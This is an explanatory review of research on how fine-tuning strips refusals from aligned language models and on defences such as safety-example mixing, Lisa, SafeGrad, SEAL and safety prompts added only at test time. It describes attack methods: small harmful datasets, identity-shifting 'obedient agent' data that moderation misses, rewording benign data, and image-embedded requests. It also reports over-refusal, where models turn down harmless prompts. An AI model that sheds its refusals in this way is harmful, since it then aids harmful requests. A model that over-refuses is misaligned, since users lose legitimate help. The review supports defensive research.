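# Preserving a language model's refusals during fine-tuning: safety examples, prompt templates, token constraints and safety-aware adapters

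## What does fine-tuning do to a model's refusals, and where can a defence act?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict a large body of text. They then align it, which means training it to follow instructions but decline harmful ones. Alignment usually combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example responses, with training on preferences between responses, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a user asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model that Meta released in 2023, how to break into someone's house, its refusal begins "I cannot fulfill your request".

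A model usually gets more training after alignment. A company may fine-tune it on its own examples so that it writes in the company's house style or does better at medical questions or code. Some companies download the weights and do this themselves, while others upload their data to a provider, which runs the training and serves the resulting model. In 2023 researchers found that this fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, sometimes even when the data contain nothing harmful.

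### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

The training data for supervised fine-tuning are pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, whose tokens are y₁ to yₙ. The standard loss, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, adds up the negative log-probability of each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

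L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives the three tokens of a short response the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over the dataset. The formula has no term for refusal, so on a dataset without harmful requests, a model that still refuses them and one that has stopped can have exactly the same loss.

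Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that most of the defences discussed here either use or modify. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

The matrices B and A together form a LoRA adapter. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix at rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096. Together they hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model is identical to the aligned one. A constant factor, α/r, scales BA, where r is the rank. After training, the provider can permanently add the scaled product to W₀, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Because BA contains the whole change to a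 layer, a defence can examine or restrict that change separately from the aligned weights.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) prompted much of the later work with their result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface and Llama-2-7B-Chat with full fine-tuning, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response for harm from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that scored 5, changed as follows.

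| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not run | 0% → 18.8% |

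An epoch is one pass through the data. The ten-example run on Llama took only five weight updates, and the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. Both runs are harmful fine-tuning, in which the data pair some harmful requests with compliant answers.

The ten "obedient agent" examples contain no harmful content, but they train the model to take on a new identity and to begin its answers with a promise to obey. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of the examples, so filtering the training data cannot be a complete defence.

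The last three rows show benign fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar dataset for models that also take images. The damage here is much smaller, but it is unintended. At the time, the possible explanations seemed to be that the model was forgetting its alignment or that training for helpfulness worked against harmlessness. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model lose more of its refusals.

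Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on only 100 Alpaca examples and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge. Full fine-tuning raised ASR from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model's ASR was still 52.7% when the 100 examples were selected so that their effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data.

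These figures are far worse than the 16% that Alpaca produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat, probably partly because the training was harsher. The 2026 runs used a learning rate two and a half times as high, batches of 20 instead of 128, and five epochs instead of one. They also damaged general ability. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, which a careful provider would probably notice.

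LoRA did much better at first. ASR was 2.4% for the Llama model and 4.5% for Qwen after 100 examples, but rose to 44.8% and 9.1% after 5,000. An adapter therefore slows the loss of refusals without preventing it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In the widest check so far, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning raised harm across 21 open-weight models with little loss of ability. They searched for the training settings that did the most harm, so their result describes a bad case rather than a typical one. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The few larger models they tested with harmful data were about as easy to corrupt.

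Fine-tuning may leave a model's refusal signal intact but make its compliance signal stronger. Guo and colleagues compared the strength of typical refusal words with that of typical compliance words at each layer, at the point where the response begins. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. The layer-by-layer comparison is better evidence that the information survives, because the final layer's activations all but determine the next token, so copying them comes close to copying the answer. This is encouraging for defences, since keeping a surviving signal dominant should be easier than teaching a lost one again.

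### Small amounts of harmful data

A large, useful dataset that contains a little harmful material is more common than a purely harmful or purely benign one. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how harm grows with the share of harmful material, using numbers from *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024). For *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 1,000 examples, most of them from SST2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The harmful score, which is the percentage of responses to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe, was 48.6 with no harmful examples in the mix, 52.6 with 5%, 55.2 with 10% and 60.0 with 20%. Accuracy on the film reviews was 94.2% both with no harmful examples and with 20%.

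The pattern is sharper with 5,000 examples. In the experiments of *Lisa* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 34.6 on clean data, 49.1 when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 53.6 at 30%, so most of the increase came from the first 5%. Task accuracy was again the same on clean data and at 30%, at 95.3%. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) found a steeper rise with LoRA, from an ASR of 13% on benign data to over 62% at the highest level of harmful data, while MMLU stayed near 46%. A customer who checks only whether the model has learned the task will not notice the rise in harmful responses.

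The starting scores in the first two experiments were high because the home-made alignment was weak. In the *Lisa* set-up, a model that spent every step on alignment data still had a harmful score of 33.8. Fine-tuning on clean film reviews therefore added almost nothing, which seems to contradict the results with Alpaca. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues say in their survey that they chose a low one, 1 × 10⁻⁵, partly because it did not raise the harmful score much. A narrow task and a low learning rate can leave refusals nearly intact, so no single figure describes the damage from benign fine-tuning.

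### What a defence has to achieve

A defence has two goals, which the survey calls resistance and stability. Resistance means the model does little harm after fine-tuning. Stability means it performs the customer's task as well as it would have without the defence.

Either goal is easy to reach alone. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, is an older method that penalises changes to important weights. In the *Lisa* experiments with 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 51.6 to 41.8, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from 95.0% to 11.6%. The model kept more of its refusals largely because it failed to learn the task. A model with a low harmful score may also be over-refusing, meaning that it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and task accuracy will not necessarily reveal this.

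Comparing harm figures between papers is hazardous. ASR and harmful score are both shares of harmful requests, but the judges behind them differ:

- Qi and colleagues, in the 2023 study, counted only responses to which GPT-4 gave the highest score for harm.
- Guo and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o mini decide whether each response was safe.
- The *Vaccine* and *Lisa* experiments relied on a moderation model that came with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers.
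- Some studies simply search the response for set phrases. A search for refusal phrases can count a garbled answer as harmful because it contains no apology.

The test questions also differ between papers. A harmfulness rate of 0.3% in one paper and a harmful score of 48.6 in another are not on the same scale, so only results from the same study can be reliably compared.

### Where a defence can act

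A provider can intervene before, during or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the provider can change alignment training so that refusals better survive what comes later. *Vaccine*, for example, adds disturbances to the model's internal activations during alignment, chosen to do the most damage, and trains the model to refuse despite them. This kind of protection is attractive mainly because it goes wherever the weights go. So far it has not held up well. Hossain and colleagues found that alignment-stage defences largely failed against attackers who tuned their training settings.

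After fine-tuning, the provider can attempt a repair, for instance by finding the weights that carry harmful behaviour and setting them to zero. Repeating the alignment for every customer is less attractive because, as Huang and colleagues point out in the survey, it costs too much and may undo some of the customer's fine-tuning.

A defence used during fine-tuning can act on changes to the model's refusals as they happen, but only where the provider controls the training run. It can alter four things.

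**The data.** The provider can remove suspicious examples, or mix in safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a safe response.

The **prompt template** is the fixed text and special tokens around a user's input. It may include a safety prompt, which tells the model to be safe, and it can differ between training and use.

**The loss.** The provider can add a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of the aligned model. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions Q and P over the same tokens, it is the sum of Q × log(Q/P) over all of them. Suppose that the aligned model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" at probability 0.9 and "Sure" at 0.1, and that the fine-tuned model gives each of them 0.5. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one is then

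0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on the order of the models, and swapping them gives 0.37. A penalty can weight all tokens equally or weight some more heavily. The first few tokens are the obvious candidates for more weight, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that harmful fine-tuning changes those the most.

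The provider can restrict **which weight updates are permitted**, either by freezing some weights or by letting an update move the model only in certain directions. The second method uses orthogonal projection, which splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it. For an update (3, 1) and the direction (1, 1), the part along the direction is (2, 2). The remainder is (1, −1), which is at right angles to it because 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If moves along (1, 1) are known to be safe, the defence keeps (2, 2) and discards the rest. If refusals depend on that direction, it keeps (1, −1) instead. The same arithmetic works for a subspace, which is a set of directions, in a matrix with millions of entries, but it is hard to know which directions to choose.

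## How do safety examples mixed into the training data preserve refusals?

The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for refusal, and the most direct remedy is to add one by training on safety examples together with the customer's data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, write the combined loss as

L_total = L_user + ρ × L_align

L_user is the average loss on the customer's examples, L_align is the average loss on the safety examples, and ρ is the weight on L_align. A provider who shuffles the two sets together implicitly sets ρ to the number of safety examples divided by the number of customer examples. With 500 safety examples and 20,000 customer examples, ρ is 0.025.

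Such a small weight can still work because a safety example pushes the model toward refusing more strongly as the model becomes less likely to refuse. Suppose the safe response begins with "I", and the model gives that token probability p. The loss on the token is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is p − 1. When p is 0.99, the gradient is −0.01 and the example hardly changes the model. If training on the customer's data lowers p to 0.2, the gradient becomes −0.8, which is 80 times as strong. The safety examples therefore interfere little with the customer's task while refusals are intact.

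Safety examples raise the probability of the tokens in a refusal. Harmless data barely counteract this because their loss hardly depends on refusals, whereas harmful examples lower the probability of those same tokens.

### Teaching refusals to a base model

The standard reference for this defence is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's published collection of people's attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each question as an instruction and generate a safe response, usually a refusal, then reviewed the responses by hand. They then trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples.

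Without any safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Harm began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. They measured harm mainly with a small model they had trained to score it from 0 to 4. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same trend, as did results for the other two models they tested.

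The extra data cost almost nothing in general ability, as these scores for LLaMA 7B show.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

The first three columns show accuracy on tests of reading, science and everyday physical reasoning. The last shows the share of 300 prompts on which ChatGPT preferred the model's response to an older OpenAI model's. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

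All three of these models were base models with no prior alignment training. The study therefore shows that a few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse while it learns to follow instructions, but not that they can preserve refusals a model already had. Preservation could well be easier, since the examples only need to maintain existing behavior. But an aligned model has usually learned to refuse from far more data, and a few hundred examples might preserve only a narrower range of its refusals.

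The evidence from aligned models is more mixed. In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 112,000 examples, about a fifth of them potentially unsafe. They added safety examples equal to 2–3% of the data, as Bianchi and colleagues recommend, and asked GPT-4 to compare this model with one fine-tuned without them. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the model with safety examples 64.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, they saw no advantage from the safety examples and left the method out of their comparison.

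### Matching the format of the customer's data

The wording of the safety examples matters as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", instead of instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. An equal mix of the two protected relatively well. Training a model to refuse requests in one form evidently carries over only partly to another form.

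Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do as I do (Safely)* how an attacker can exploit the fact that a customer's dataset can have a far more unusual format than a plain question. Most of their experiments test preservation because they used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on seven datasets with definite answers, such as multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. With the usual prompts for each dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) on a set of harmful instructions stayed at 0%, according to a classifier built for the purpose.

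Eiras and colleagues then reworded the same harmless data in three ways. The first used the "obedient agent" prompt from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, the second used another language model to rewrite each item as an open-ended instruction with a full response, and the third combined the two. On six of the seven datasets, the most damaging rewording raised ASR by at least 25 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version.

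Ordinary safety examples are a weak defence here because their format differs from that of the customer's data. A model can fit both datasets by learning to refuse requests in the plain format and obey those in the customer's format. Eiras and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase the safety examples into the style of the customer's data. If every customer example opens with a promise to obey, so does every safety example, and the model can tell them apart only by the content of the request.

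One experiment measured GPT-3.5's attack success rate when safety examples were mixed into PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning, at a rate of 10%.

| Rewording of the customer's data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Paraphrased safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient agent | 56.0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0% |

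Task accuracy was mostly unharmed, but with the open-ended instructions it fell from 76.1% to 68.9% with paraphrased safety examples and to 20.9% with unparaphrased ones.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixing in 1% paraphrased safety examples usually brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. Ordinary safety examples left ASR above 40% against the combined rewording, even when they made up half of the data. In one test, where each third of the PIQA data was reworded differently, ordinary examples raised ASR from 7.5% to 27.9%, which surprised Eiras and colleagues. Paraphrased examples lowered it to zero in the same test.

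Paraphrasing may require the provider to rewrite the whole safety set for every customer. An attacker could also design training data to mislead the paraphrasing model, for example into writing harmful responses instead of safe ones. Paraphrasing also does not help with unfamiliar kinds of request, on which safety examples can fail for other reasons. Another variant ties the safety examples to a secret prompt, changing the template instead of the customer's format.

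Models that accept images are an extreme case of a change in format. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, a safety set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and responses. They added it to the training data of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, and it made up 0.3% of the resulting mix. The share of harmful instructions about harmless images that the model answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. The attack success rate of FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside an image, fell from 90.4% to zero.

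Zong and colleagues also tried the text-only examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* on the same model. These eliminated harmful answers to plain text requests but lowered ASR on FigStep only to 87.0%. Refusals transferred much better to new topics than to new formats. After training on a subset of VLGuard with every privacy example removed, the model still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the test.

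### Over-refusal

Adding too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless prompts. The usual test for this over-refusal is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 of these prompts. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B refused more than half of them, although its scores on the general benchmarks had not changed.

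They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. That seems plausible, because if most training prompts that mention killing or shooting are paired with refusals, the model can easily lower its loss by refusing whenever those words appear. Training then does little to teach the model the difference between killing a person and killing weeds.

Ordinary data help correct over-refusal even when they are not chosen for that purpose. In a separate experiment, Zong and colleagues trained a finished LLaVA model further on VLGuard alone, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. When they added 5,000 examples from the model's original training data, it answered 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca worked just as well. Vicuna, the language model from which LLaVA was built, had answered only 74.0%. The model trained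 on the mixed data refused fewer harmless prompts than Vicuna because training on images had first made it more compliant with harmless and harmful requests alike.

Similarly, Eiras and colleagues found that their paraphrased examples typically led to more refusals on XSTest than the ordinary ones, but every fine-tuned model still refused less than the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused 78% of the prompts. Zong and colleagues found that the same original model answered 68.4% of XSTest prompts, which implies a refusal rate of about 32%. The first study used 50 prompts and the second 250, and their system prompts may also have differed, so over-refusal rates, like ASR, are hard to compare across papers.

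### When harmful examples outnumber safety examples

Mixing in safety examples becomes less reliable when the customer's data include harmful examples. Yi and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an aligned model that Google released in 2025. They used 1,000 customer examples, mostly film reviews, and 100 safety examples. This time, the judge for the harmful score was the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. When 5% of the customer's data were harmful, the score was 3.1 with safety examples and 34.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. When 25% were harmful, the score with safety examples rose to 37.5.

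This is unsurprising, since there were 100 safety examples against 50 harmful ones at 5% and 250 at 25%. A provider could add more safety examples, but it does not know how many harmful ones it needs to offset, and too many safety examples cause over-refusal. Three later kinds of method aim to make a limited safety set more effective. The first controls how training moves between the two datasets, the second changes the gradient, and the third gives suspicious customer examples less weight.

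### Lisa: alternating between safety and customer data

In the basic version of the method in *Lisa*, the provider trains the model for K₁ steps on safety data, then for K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeats this cycle until training ends. K₁ and K₂ set the balance between safety and the customer's task.

Safety steps take computing time and do nothing for the customer's task, so a provider will want few of them. In the *Lisa* experiments on a Llama-2-7B model aligned in-house, with 10% harmful data, the harmful score depended heavily on how each cycle of 1,000 steps was divided between safety steps and steps on the customer's task.

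| Safety steps / customer steps | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6 |

With only 100 safety steps, the defence reversed less than a fifth of the damage. During a long customer phase, the weights move far towards a solution that suits only the customer's data. The short safety phase then moves them part of the way back, and the next customer phase undoes this correction. This explanation fits measurements taken during training, which showed that with few safety steps, the weights moved further between phases, the loss on the safety data rose, and the combined gradient did not settle near zero.

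Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", limits this movement with a proximal term, which is a penalty on distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase. Let f be the loss on the safety data and h the loss on the customer's data. One cycle then has two steps:

1. Starting from the current weights w_t, train on safety data to lower f(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_t‖². Call the result v.
2. Starting from v, train on customer data to lower h(w) + (λ/2)‖w − v‖². The result is the starting point for the next cycle.

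The expression ‖w − v‖² is the squared distance between two sets of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is 0 after the safety phase, and the customer's loss is ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Without the penalty, a long customer phase moves the weight all the way to 10. With the penalty, the minimum is at 10/(1 + λ), which is 5 for λ = 1 and 1 for λ = 9. The weight goes no further than this minimum however long the phase lasts, which leaves less to repair in the next safety phase.

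In the main comparison, with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps, alternation alone gave a harmful score of 49.0 and Lisa gave 40.2. Accuracy on the film reviews was 94.8%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on safety data alone left the harmful score at about 34, so Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the preventable damage. For the same number of steps, Lisa took about 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used 3 GB more memory.

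Most of the protection seems to come from the distance penalty. Without safety data, the penalty lowered the harmful score to 32.3, below Lisa's, but accuracy fell to 87.3% because the model stayed too close to its starting weights. Alternating with safety data lets the weights move further over the whole run but makes the model somewhat less safe. The restriction reduced accuracy more on school mathematics, where Llama-2-7B scored 17.9% with Lisa and 22.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, although Mistral-7B did slightly better with Lisa.

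Later tests have been less favourable to Lisa. In the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-IT, its harmful score rose from 13.1 at 5% harmful data to 44.5 at 25%, and it did worse than plain mixing throughout. Lisa did better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it averaged 21.8 and plain mixing averaged 30.3. Neither method was reliable once a substantial share of the data was harmful.

### SafeGrad: removing the conflict from the gradient

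Yi and colleagues attribute these failures to conflicting gradients. A gradient points in the direction that raises a loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. If the customer gradient and the safety gradient point in broadly opposite directions, a step that helps with one objective hurts the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. The similarity was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data, and −0.16 when all of the customer's data were harmful.

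The values are small, but training repeats the conflict at every step. SafeGrad checks for it each time. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, it removes from the customer gradient the part that opposes the safety gradient:

g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_align) / ‖g_align‖²] × g_align

It then adds ρ × g_align and updates the weights. If there is no conflict, the customer gradient stays as it is.

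Take a model with two weights, a safety gradient of (1, 1) and a customer gradient of (1, −5). Their dot product is 1 − 5 = −4, so they conflict. With ρ = 1, plain mixing adds them to get (2, −4). The dot product of this sum with the safety gradient is −2, which means that a small step would still make the safety loss rise. SafeGrad first divides −4 by the squared length of the safety gradient, which is 2, to get −2. The corrected customer gradient is

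(1, −5) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, −3)

This is at right angles to the safety gradient, (1, 1). Adding the safety gradient gives (4, −2), whose dot product is 2 with the safety gradient and 14 with the original customer gradient. Both are positive, so a small step against this combined gradient lowers both losses. The customer's loss falls more slowly than under plain mixing, where the dot product with the customer gradient would be 22.

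SafeGrad also changes the safety loss from training on a fixed refusal to penalising the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the aligned model and the model being trained, measured on the safety examples. Each example then carries more information, because the full distribution includes the probability the aligned model gives to every possible next token, while a fixed refusal specifies only one. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6 with the KL loss and 31.5 with the ordinary loss.

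The table gives the harmful scores on Gemma-3-4B-IT for all the methods that Yi and colleagues compared and that appear above.

| Harmful share of customer data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain mixing | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 4.2 |

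SafeGrad's average accuracy on the film reviews was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It used almost four times as much memory over time as ordinary fine-tuning, largely because the KL loss requires running the aligned model alongside the one being trained. A version of SafeGrad with the ordinary safety loss used half as much memory over time and had a harmful score of 11.7 with 20% harmful data.

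That less demanding version still did far better than plain mixing, but the projection may not be the only reason. SafeGrad gives the safety loss the same weight as the customer's loss, whereas shuffling 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives it about a tenth of that weight. The projection's guarantee also holds only for small steps and for the safety examples in the current batch. On harmless data, where the gradients barely conflict on average, SafeGrad works much like an ordinary weighted mixture.

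### Giving suspicious examples less weight

The remaining approach uses the safety examples to choose which of the customer's examples to train on. SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on both datasets and the other on the customer's data alone. If the first copy fits a customer example much worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with the safety data, and SEAL lowers its rank. The provider then fine-tunes on the highest-ranked examples, by default the top 80%. To save memory, Shen and colleagues left out the second copy in their experiments and treated its loss as zero.

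On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 preferred the SEAL-trained model's responses to harmful requests over those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 69.3% of the time, and 77.3% when the provider also mixed in safety examples. Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary fine-tuning, though the provider can reuse the ranking for the same dataset. Some of the benefit may come from training on less data. On Merlinite-7B, training on a random 20% of the examples improved safety as much as training on SEAL's best 20%. SEAL was clearly better than random selection only when the provider kept 80% of the examples.

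*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which adjusts the weight of each customer example during fine-tuning. At each step, the model trains on the safety data and the weighted customer data. An example's weight then falls if its loss is above the weighted average and rises if it is below. Suppose a harmful example has a loss of 2.0, a harmless one has a loss of 0.5, and both start with a weight of one half. The average is 1.25, so the harmful example's weight falls and the harmless one's rises. When Hu and colleagues instead let each weight depend only on the example's own loss, all the weights fell and the model learned little of the customer's task. The method is Bayesian because it treats the weights as unknown quantities and adds random noise to each update to sample plausible values.

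The results are the strongest of any method here. On Llama-2-7B, the harmful score stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 as the share of harmful customer examples rose from zero to 20%, and was 1.8 when all of them were harmful. At 20%, the score was 61.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1 with Lisa. The scheduler also worked with just 100 safety examples, scoring 1.7 at a harmful share of 10%.

The main experiments with both SafeGrad and the scheduler favoured the defence, because the safety examples, the harmful training examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails or an extended version of it. The safety examples therefore closely resembled what they were meant to counter, and the work on paraphrasing suggests that this matters. But Hu and colleagues also tested unfamiliar harmful data and identity-shifting examples like those of the "obedient agent", and report harmful scores of around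 1. Over-refusal is a larger gap in the experiments on Lisa, SafeGrad and the scheduler, because their main metrics were harmful score and task accuracy, which can both miss it.

Weighting helps less when no example is harmful. Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on harmless data with Llama-2-7B-Chat, keeping 90% of the examples. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's responses to harmful requests better than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model 52.6% of the time. When they dropped a random 10% of the examples instead, the figure was 53.5%.

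## Why does a model stay safer when it is tested with a different prompt template?

Ordinary safety examples can fail because a model learns to refuse in one format and comply in another. But if fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly in the format of the training data, a provider can keep more of them by serving the finished model in a different format. The prompt template is the easiest part of the format to change, because the provider writes it and can change it without altering the customer's data or the training loss.

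### What a template contains

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared several prompt templates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If a user types "What is 7 × 8?", the model receives the following under three of the templates:

| Template | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | A marker that opens the user's turn, then "Question: What is 7 × 8?", then a marker that closes the turn |
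| Alpaca | The same two markers, with a sentence between them explaining that an instruction follows, the question under the heading "Instruction", and an empty heading "Response" |
| Safety prompt | The plain template with an extra system section before the question, which begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" |

The safety prompt is the one Meta used when it evaluated Llama 2. It contains instructions not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content or give false information. Lyu and colleagues also tried two "text" templates, which leave out the turn markers, so the model receives a document to continue instead of a message to answer.

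Lyu and colleagues recommend that the provider fine-tune the model without a safety prompt, then add one to every request once the model is in use. They call this Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). It departs from the usual advice, which is to keep the same template in training and in use because any difference might hurt performance on the customer's task.

### The results on school mathematics

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K math problems for six epochs, once with each template, and tested every model with every template. They repeated the training with three random seeds. They counted a response towards the attack success rate (ASR) only if GPT-4 gave it the highest harm score, as in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study.

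AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful instructions, showed little of the damage. A model fine-tuned and tested with the plain template had an ASR of 0.26% on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore wrote DirectHarm4, which has 100 direct requests in each of four categories: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. The same model's ASR on this set was 11%. They chose these categories because fine-tuned models often complied with such requests, so DirectHarm4 exposes lost refusals well but exaggerates how often a typical harmful request would succeed.

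Each cell below gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Template in training | Plain in use | Alpaca in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% / 20.32% | 4.75% / 20.62% | 0.00% / 6.52% |
| Plain | 11.00% / 33.39% | 20.50% / 24.74% | **1.08% / 30.00%** |
| Alpaca | 8.08% / 15.57% | 46.42% / 33.08% | **1.00% / 21.76%** |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% / 31.59% | 18.92% / 31.01% | 18.08% / 33.51% |

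The bold cells are PTST. A cautious provider would probably have used the safety prompt in both training and testing, but this gave an ASR of 18.08%, worse than never using a safety prompt. Using it only in testing lowered ASR to 1.08% and reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. The model kept most of its accuracy gain from fine-tuning, even though it had never been trained on mathematics problems with the safety prompt attached.

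Each column shows results for one test template, and in each column the model fine-tuned with that same template was the least safe. Matching the training template therefore matters, but using a different one doesn't guarantee safety. The model trained with the plain template had an ASR of 20.5% with the Alpaca template, almost twice its ASR with the plain template. A different template can also eliminate the benefit of fine-tuning. The model trained with the Alpaca template scored only 15.57% with the plain template, which is lower than the score before fine-tuning.

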